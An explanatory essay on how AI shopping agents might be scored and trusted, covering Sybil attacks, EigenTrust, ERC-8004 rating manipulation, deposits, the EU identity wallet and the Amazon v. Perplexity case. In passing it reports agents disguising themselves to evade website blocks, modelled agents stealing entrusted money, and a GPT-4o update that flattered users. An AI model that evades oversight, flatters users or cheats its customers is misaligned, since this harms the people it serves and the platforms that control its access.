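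Friedman and Resnick use a game to show how free name changes can reward cheating. Two players who cooperate get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1, and if both cheat they get nothing. When changing names is free, a cheat can get 2 from a new victim every round, instead of the 1 from cooperating. Established players can prevent this by cheating every newcomer once. Someone who keeps cheating and changing names then alternates between losing 1 and gaining 2, an average of 0.5 a round, which is less than the 1 from cooperating. But each honest newcomer also loses 1 on arrival, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying dues."

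An entry fee would let members trust newcomers immediately, but it would keep out people who have little to gain from joining. Friedman and Resnick also propose a certificate that gives each person one permanent name in each community, unconnected to their real identity. People could stay anonymous but couldn't escape a bad record by changing names, though someone would have to ensure that nobody got two certificates for the same community.

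Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, tried to get by with less. They wanted to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks, where users download directly from one another's computers. EigenTrust gives each computer a trust value that depends on who has rated it:

T(*i*) = (1 − *a*) × Σ T(*j*) × R(*j*, *i*) + *a* × P(*i*)

R(*j*, *i*) is the share of computer *j*'s good ratings that went to computer *i*, and a rating counts for more when it comes from a trusted computer. P(*i*) gives starting trust to a few computers chosen in advance, such as those of the network's founders, and *a* sets how much that starting trust matters. A thousand fake computers that give good ratings only to one another end up with no trust, because no trusted computer has rated them well. A cheater can still earn some trust by sharing good files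 and then pass it on to its fake computers.

EigenTrust closely resembles PageRank. It needs a list of trusted founders for the same reason that Google needs known good sources, and whoever picks the founders is a small central authority.

### The reputation standard of 2013

Email engineers tried to make reputation scorers interchangeable rather than replace them. The Internet Engineering Task Force set up a working group whose charter, *Reputation Services* (IETF, 2011), called for reputation reporting "by independent services". The French network engineer Bortzmeyer (2013), in *RFC 7072 : A Reputation Query Protocol*, describes the aim as a standard alternative to the many improvised methods then in use.

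The group published four documents in November 2013, including Borenstein and Kucherawy's design, and disbanded the same month with its work finished. To prevent lock-in, the standard requires all scorers in a field such as email to use the same rating scale, so a receiver can combine several scorers' ratings or switch scorers without learning a new system.

The standard never caught on with the large mailbox providers. All four of its documents are still at "Proposed Standard", the entry level for IETF standards, but so are many protocols in daily use.

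Borenstein and Kucherawy's standard left the making of scores to the scorers, so it made scores easier to exchange but no easier to produce. A small mail server could have queried ten scorers in the same format, but the companies with the best data, such as Google and Yahoo, had no obvious reason to be among them. Querying a scorer also sacrifices some privacy, because it reveals whose mail the receiver is getting.

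### ERC-8004 in practice

ERC-8004, the blockchain standard favored by many who want portable reputation, goes further by putting the ratings themselves in public. It defines three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing the agent and its services. The owner can transfer the token, so a buyer can acquire an agent's good record along with it.
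- The reputation registry stores ratings. A client submits a number, with tags for what it measures, and can attach evidence such as proof of payment.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the job and has money at stake on the answer.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch early that year to May 13. The standard's validation registry, intended for high-stakes work, had not launched on any of the three by then.

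| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

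Of the 173,473 registered agents, only about 12,000 had a valid file that listed a service, whether or not the service worked. More than half of the agents registered on Ethereum had no file. Among the agents on BNB Smart Chain with a usable description, 85 percent used one of two templates.

The registry's ratings have no common scale. Some reviewers used 0 to 5, others used 0 to 100, and several hundred ratings on Base were revenue figures. The registry's built-in summary takes a plain average of them all. One agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Limiting ratings to 100 would prevent this, but a typical agent would still need only one more perfect rating to raise its average above 90.

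The registry doesn't check that a reviewer has ever dealt with the agent. Almost 99 percent of ratings on Ethereum, and an even higher share on the other two blockchains, came with no proof of payment or link to a task. An owner can't rate its own agent, but it can open another wallet and rate the agent from there.

Xiong and colleagues looked for such wallets by tracing where each reviewer's first money came from and flagging those who shared a source. This can flag innocent people, since two strangers who withdrew their first coins from the same exchange might look related. But other evidence also suggests manipulation. Groups of linked wallets went through long lists of agents and gave them the same scores with the same tags, and one wallet on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

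It isn't clear that most of the flagged ratings were fraudulent. On Ethereum they raised scores by a median of 11 points among agents that also had other ratings, but on BNB Smart Chain they lowered them by 9. Many look like automated filler from platforms that wanted their listings to have some ratings. There was also little money to steal, since the median agent on Base had received about 70 cents in x402 payments. Xiong and colleagues didn't try to show that anyone lost money because of a fake rating.

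Supporters of ERC-8004 can fairly reply that it was never meant to produce a score. The standard warns against averaging everyone's ratings and leaves others to decide which reviewers to believe. Xiong and colleagues accept this, but found that the systems for rating reviewers that the standard relies on did not yet exist.

They suggest several repairs, including fixed scales, medians instead of averages, and required proof of a real transaction. These would offer limited protection. A cheat has to control over half the ratings to control a median, but the average rated agent on Base has only about four, so five fake ratings would be enough and would cost less than two cents. An agent's owner could also produce genuine proof of payment by paying the agent from a second wallet, losing only the transaction fees.

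Xiong and colleagues also recommend limiting how much influence each person has, no matter how many wallets they use. This is probably the most important fix, and it is the one that requires knowing who people are.

### How much a cheat loses

Even accurate ratings would deter an agent from cheating only if starting again under a new name were expensive. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that attracts more business as its ratings improve and its record gets longer. In each period, the agent can either serve its customers honestly for a fee or steal part of the money entrusted to it and restart with almost no record.

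A better reputation gives an agent more to lose, but Gatta and colleagues show that it can also make stealing more tempting, because customers trust the agent with more money. In their main numerical example, the agent can earn 6 cents in fees on each dollar it handles or steal 70 cents of it. If the agent values each period's income at 90 percent of the previous period's, earning 6 cents every period forever is worth 60 cents today. The theft is worth more, so each extra dollar of business makes stealing more attractive. At 95 percent, the same fees are worth $1.20, so a growing reputation makes the agent more honest.

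These results hold when reputations change slowly. They come from a theoretical model with no data on real agents, and the conclusion depends heavily on how patient the agent is.

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows the effect of recovery time. Suppose an honest agent earns 100 a month and values each month's income at 95 percent of the previous month's. Its future income is worth 100/(1 − 0.95), or 2,000. If it cheats, it earns nothing until customers trust its new name, and then earns 100 a month again.

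| Months until customers trust the new name | Income lost by cheating |
|---|---|
| 3 | 285 |
| 6 | 530 |
| 24 | 1,416 |
| Never | 2,000 |

If the agent can steal 500, cheating is profitable if customers trust it again after three months, but not if they take six. Reputation therefore deters cheating only when customers are slow to trust newcomers.

If trust takes 24 months to build, an honest new agent also gives up 1,416 of the 2,000 it could have earned, and many operators won't bother to start. Even when its records are public, a registry that grants trust quickly barely punishes cheats, while one that grants it slowly protects existing agents from newcomers.

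It also matters whether a cheat keeps its good record. An agent that satisfies 1,000 customers and robs the next one still has 99.9 percent positive ratings. Gatta and colleagues find that a well-established agent has more incentive to cheat if it can keep its name and most of its record after a theft than if it has to start again. A registry therefore shouldn't treat a theft as one bad rating among many.

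### Deposits

If customers won't wait years to trust an agent, the agent can put down a stake, which is money it loses if it cheats. The customer doesn't need to know who owns the agent. In the three-month example, an agent that could steal 1,000 would lose only 285 in income, so a stake of just over 715 would make cheating unprofitable.

But an honest agent has to tie up the money too. If that money could earn 1 percent a month elsewhere, a stake of 715 costs the agent about 7 of its monthly income of 100. Gatta and colleagues find that larger stakes also lead honest agents to put less effort into their work, because staking makes each extra customer less profitable. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. When locking up money costs enough, a larger stake can even increase the busiest agents' temptation to cheat, though under the model's main assumptions it never makes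 an otherwise honest agent cheat.

The burden that stakes place on small operators depends on how the registry sets them. Gatta and colleagues make the stake proportional to the business the agent handles, so a small agent needs only a small stake. That is easier on newcomers than the extra collateral that Chishti and colleagues suggest.

A stake also requires someone to decide whether the agent cheated. That is easy if the agent took the money and delivered nothing, but harder if a customer says a research report was poor. ERC-8183, a draft standard for paying agents through blockchain escrow, gives the decision to an "evaluator", who releases the customer's money or refunds it. An evaluator that many customers use would have much the same power as a private scorer, and might earn more from a bribe than from its fee.

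### Whoever adds up the ratings

The three blockchains held 155,000 ratings by May, more than anyone choosing an agent will read, so somebody has to turn them into a score. Xiong and colleagues mention one company, Helixa, that ignores the registry's average and calculates its own score from 0 to 100 for agents on Base.

Open data doesn't prevent one scorer from dominating. Links between web pages were public and anyone could publish an email blocklist, yet Google and Spamhaus ended up with most of the users. An open agent registry could easily produce the same result. The valuable part would be the method for detecting fake reviewers, which the scorer would keep secret so they couldn't adapt.

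Open ratings still weaken the scorer's position. A competitor can copy the whole rating history on its first day, whereas Google's competitors had to collect their own clicks. An agent's operator can read every rating behind a bad score and point out the fakes, which no sender can do with Gmail. If one scorer becomes biased or greedy, receivers can move to another without every agent having to rebuild its reputation.

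That advantage would shrink if the leading scorer added private data, such as card disputes or website traffic, to the public ratings. Visa and Cloudflare already have such data, and combining it with the public ratings would probably produce a more accurate score than the ratings alone. Open registries therefore look more useful as a check on private scores than as a replacement.

### Europe's identity wallet

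According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, making sure that each person has only one identity can be expensive because it takes manual or in-person checks. The issuing authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Governments already do all this for passports and identity cards at taxpayers' expense, so those documents may be the cheapest source of unique identities.

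*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy run by agents on a public blockchain, with every agent traceable to a responsible human owner. The "Registrar" that ties agents to owners comes with the system, and participants don't elect it. The design therefore has an authority where identities enter the system, as Douceur would have expected.

Europe's legal basis is the eIDAS regulation of 2014, which has applied since 2016. It required EU countries to recognize one another's electronic identity schemes for access to public services, and created common rules for electronic signatures and seals, the equivalent for companies. An amendment adopted in 2024 added the identity wallet, a phone app in which people can keep official credentials and show only what is needed, such as proof that they are over 18.

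The amendment gave each member state until the end of 2026 to offer a wallet, and gave banks and the largest online platforms roughly another year to accept it. Using one is voluntary, so a shop that gets an order from an agent in December 2026 can't assume that the customer has a wallet. The European Commission proposed a separate wallet for businesses in November 2025, which would matter for agents that order stock or pay invoices.

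If people do adopt the wallet, it could give merchants much of the information they need. Birch's list includes whether the customer is real, is old enough, has the payment card and agreed to the purchase. He notes that a merchant shouldn't learn everything about the customer, and European privacy law doesn't allow it to. The customer could also sign an instruction to the agent, much like the one in Mastercard's draft standard. A qualified electronic signature, the strongest kind under eIDAS, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one throughout the EU. Shops would need a common format for these instructions before their software could check them.

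Companies are a weak point because setting up a new one costs little in many countries, so a dishonest operator could change companies almost as easily as a spammer changes domains. Birch says that if the chain of authority starts with a shell company, the agent's credential is "a well-signed statement about nobody". The certificate would have to identify the people who control the company, as Mastercard's MATCH list does for merchants.

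A shop could sue over an unpaid order for 10,000 euros, but suing over 40 euros wouldn't be worth the cost, so for small orders it would still want to know how the customer's agent had behaved elsewhere. The wallet's privacy protections deliberately make that difficult, because shops aren't supposed to use it to track a person across sites. Friedman and Resnick's certificates could reconcile the two aims by giving each person one lasting pseudonym for all the shops in a shared scheme. The wallet supports pseudonyms, but a person who could create several for the same scheme could escape a bad record by switching to a new one.

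Proof of identity would also be excessive for much of what agents do. An agent that looks up a train timetable shouldn't have to show who its user is, and if websites started requiring this, people would lose the ability to read the web anonymously. Friedman and Resnick gave the example of support groups for people with AIDS, which could not function without some anonymity.

The wallet could replace part of a private scorer's work for large purchases by European buyers. It would do little for a developer in Nairobi whose customers are also outside Europe. That developer would still have to apply to Visa or Cloudflare, or put down a deposit.

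## Where AI agents resemble senders, merchants and websites, and where they do not

Email, payment and search scorers judge parties that act for themselves. A shopping agent acts for a person who may already be the shop's customer, and the company that built the agent may be as large as the shop. How well the older systems predict what will happen to agents depends on these differences and on whether the five forces that critics blame for concentrated scoring work the same way on agents.

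### The five forces

The advantage of having more data is probably weaker when scoring well-known agents. A spammer can send from a thousand addresses, and only a scorer that sees a lot of mail can connect them. With agents, anyone who checks the signatures can tell which requests come from the same one. If most agents that visit a shop come from a handful of companies, even a medium-sized shop soon sees enough of each to judge it. A large scorer still has an advantage in judging agents the shop has seen only once or twice. Klein and colleagues found a similar pattern in search, where a small engine matched Google on popular queries but did much worse on the rest.

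New AI agents face more distrust than new merchants or email senders. A new merchant has to give its acquirer the owners' names, but anyone can create an agent's signing key for free. Many websites also refuse agents simply because they are software, which doesn't happen to a new shop or newsletter.

Whoever bears the loss also has more power, because a shop can lose money on an agent that does nothing wrong. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about 10 percent of its revenue, according to Maruccia's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Sponsored listings have little effect on software that goes straight to the right product. Semafor's *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (2026) predicts that retailers that sell their customers' attention will resist agents. Amazon may therefore gain much more by refusing an honest agent than Gmail does by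 refusing an honest newsletter.

Bundling is about as strong as before for small websites, which get bot detection from the company that delivers their pages, but the largest retailers can build their own detection.

It is too early to say whether scorers will keep their criteria secret. They can safely disclose more about an agent's recorded conduct than about how they detect disguised agents. Secrecy therefore depends partly on how many agents identify themselves, and some have a good reason not to.

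### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop inside the user's Amazon account. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that Amazon tried to stop it with technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that Perplexity declined to use a user agent that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant.

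Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that it had disguised Comet as a human user. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

Amazon's suit against Perplexity relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law of 1986, and a similar California law. A central question, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), was whether the user's consent was enough or Amazon's terms took priority. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction against Comet. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From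 Amazon*). The appeals court paused the order eight days later, and it never took effect.

At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung said that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", according to a wire report on Stockopedia. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a shopper's address at checkout. Amazon has since compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

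On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction without choosing an analogy. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for an item, the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the help of what they called "a tool, not a person".

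They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

The ruling covers only what "access" means under the two hacking laws, so it does not give agents or their users a right to enter a website. The court left other claims open and said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling also depends on how Comet works. Wilson Sonsini advises agent companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other companies' websites. Meta's agent, Muse, runs on Meta's cloud computers, so the same reasoning might not protect Meta.

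On September 10, the appeals court refused Amazon's request for a rehearing by the full court, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court, where the case continues. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

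### Did losing in court lead to more blocking?

Amazon seems to use technical blocks whether or not the law is on its side. It tried to block Comet before it sued, and Modern Retail (2025) reports that it was already blocking several of OpenAI's web agents in November 2025. It blocked Muse on September 20, ten days after the court refused a rehearing. Although the timing suggests that a website turns to technical defenses when it can't use hacking law, Amazon couldn't have blocked Muse much earlier, because Meta launched it only that month.

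Amazon's block on Muse wasn't based on a reputation score either. Amazon objected that the agent doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords. But after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the app, Amazon blocked every Muse user, however well that person's agent had behaved.

The ruling could matter more to smaller shops. If the agent's developer isn't liable under hacking law, a shop's remaining legal options include enforcing its terms against its own customers. Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, worries that websites may impose more restrictions through contract terms, which users could violate without knowing it. Few shops will want to sue their customers, and a shop that wants to keep agents out will find it easier to buy detection from Cloudflare or one of its competitors. The case slightly favors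 the prediction that scoring will concentrate. It also gives some support to the view that law will decide the outcome, but so far the courts have ruled only on who can't be sued under hacking law.

One difference from email favors the companies. A newsletter's readers seldom notice that it has gone to spam, but Muse users who tried to shop on Amazon saw a popup notice that the agent was unauthorized. They can complain or shop elsewhere. Shopify, which runs online stores for other businesses, welcomed Muse, according to Semafor, and *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (Schwab and Leeson, 2026) found retailers still divided in November. A shop that refuses good agents by mistake can lose sales to one that doesn't, so it has a reason to pay for accurate scores.

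The dispute also shows why an honest agent might avoid identifying itself. An honest email sender gains from a DKIM signature because receivers can then credit it with its good record, but if Perplexity had named the Assistant, Amazon could have blocked it at once. A disguised agent can't build a record under its own name, yet signing will spread only to the extent that websites treat signed agents better.

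### Who or what gets the score

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes an AI agent's model, which does the planning, from its "harness", which turns the model's output into actions, and its "scaffold", which gives it tools and memory. Two operators can run the same model with different tools and approval rules, so one may need the user's consent for every purchase while the other doesn't. A receiver that wants to score an agent therefore has to choose what to attach the score to, such as the model or the operator.

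| What the receiver scores | What the score gets wrong |
|---|---|
| The model | Careful operators suffer for careless ones that use the same model |
| The developer | A fault in one product hurts its others |
| The operator's signing key | All users who share the key get the same score |
| The user | The score is fairest to each person, but websites can use it to track people |

Shared keys cause the same trouble as shared IP addresses. Suppose a website blocks a key if more than 1 percent of the requests made with it are abusive, and all users send the same number of requests. A platform with 100,000 users, 500 of them abusive, has a rate of 0.5 percent, so all 500 abusers get in. A platform with 50 users, one of them abusive, has a rate of 2 percent, so the website also turns away the 49 honest users. Such a rule favors large platforms, which supports the prediction of concentration.

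Giving each user a separate key would fix this, but each user would then be a newcomer, and a bad user could ask for a new key. A platform can prevent that by checking its users' identities, and a public identity system could do the same for all platforms. The problem with shared keys therefore also supports the view that public identity will be the deciding factor.

Shops with customer accounts can also judge the customer. The Assistant shops inside a customer's Amazon account, which has a history of orders, returns and payments. Amazon could rely on that history and care less about the software, as it presumably does when a customer changes browsers. A small shop dealing with a first-time buyer has no such history, so it has more use for an outside scorer.

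### When the model changes overnight

When a developer replaces the model behind an agent, the agent can keep its name and key. Chatbots provide some evidence of how much the agent's behavior might change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March 2023 version distinguished prime numbers from composite ones with 84 percent accuracy, and the June version with 51 percent. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to a later model, GPT-4o, within days because it had made the model flatter users excessively. In both cases the product kept its name while its behavior changed, though neither involved an agent spending money.

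An old record can hide such a change. Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 orders without a mistake, then starts getting 5 percent of orders wrong after an update. After 100 more orders, its lifetime error rate is only 0.45 percent. If shops refuse agents with error rates above 1 percent, the agent can make about 250 orders after the update before they refuse it.

A scorer could count only the latest 100 orders, which would reveal the problem quickly but make the score depend more on chance. An agent that always gets one order in 200 wrong would show an error rate above 1 percent in about 9 percent of such samples. A scorer that sees 10,000 of the agent's orders a day can use a short period and still have a large sample, while a shop that sees 100 a month can't. Frequent updates thus give large scorers back some of the data advantage that signatures take away.

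This favors the large private scorers and weakens the case for portable reputation, because an operator that moves its agent to a new marketplace may bring a record earned by a model it no longer uses. An open registry could record the model version with each rating, but it would have to rely on the operator to report the version truthfully. Resetting the record after every update would be worse, since honest agents would have to start over as untrusted newcomers each time their developers improved them.

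Updates can also make a bad record out of date. A developer can fix a fault for every user at once, so a five-year penalty like MATCH's would last long after the fault was gone.

### A few large agent companies

Gmail and Spamhaus mostly judge parties much smaller than themselves, but some of the companies behind AI agents are larger than the scorers. OpenAI's economic research team estimated that its web agents help answer about 50 million shopping queries a day, according to Modern Retail, and Meta's Muse has been downloaded 10 million times. Neither figure measures market share, because the OpenAI count includes questions such as how much running shoes cost, and a download isn't a purchase. But they show that a few companies already reach very large numbers of shoppers.

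A shop that refuses such a company's agents may lose many customers, so a company's size should help its agents gain access. Amazon is a counterexample, since Maruccia reports that it is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, and it blocked Muse even though Meta is a business partner.

Large companies can get deals more easily than small ones. *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, from the research firm Forrester, discusses a partnership between the two companies and forecasts that OpenAI's technology will improve Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, and help bring buying by agents to the mass market. A start-up with 500 users couldn't expect Amazon to negotiate a similar partnership with it.

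Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports that critics have also noticed that Amazon's rules for outside agents protect Rufus, its own shopping assistant. Mailbox providers that filter newsletters don't usually publish competing ones, so Google is a closer precedent. The European Commission fined it in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act for ranking its own shopping and hotel results above those of other companies. The presence of large agent companies therefore strengthens two of the predictions. Small operators face concentration among both scorers and their own competitors, and regulators tend to take up disputes between the largest companies.

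### Agents that score shops and other agents

Agents also score the shops that score them. TechRadar's *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new shopping agent* describes tools from OpenAI and Perplexity that compare prices, check reviews and pick the best options. A search engine shows a page of results, and a shopper may look at several. An agent told to buy a laptop under $1,000 may choose one shop, and the others won't know it considered them.

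When an agent chooses a laptop for a shopper, its developer can learn from whether the shopper accepts the choice or returns the laptop. Google learns from clicks in much the same way. Search is also the strongest precedent for the claim that better scores create dominant companies, so this feedback favors the prediction of concentration. The dominant scorers might then be OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as Cloudflare and Visa.

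When shops and AI agents score each other, each side has some leverage. A shop that blocks an agent gives up that agent's recommendations, and an agent company that ranks a shop unfairly risks losing access to the shop's prices. Websites almost never had that kind of power over Google. A shop's leverage depends on its size, however, because OpenAI would lose little if a family shoe shop blocked its agents.

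Agents will also have to judge each other. Reid and colleagues write that some already deal with unknown counterparties on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. Open registries could be more useful to agents than they have been so far, because an agent can read thousands of ratings before a small purchase, which a person won't do. The agent would still need a way to spot fake ratings. Most users would probably leave that to the agent's developer, so a single company could end up choosing which reviewers millions of buyers rely on.
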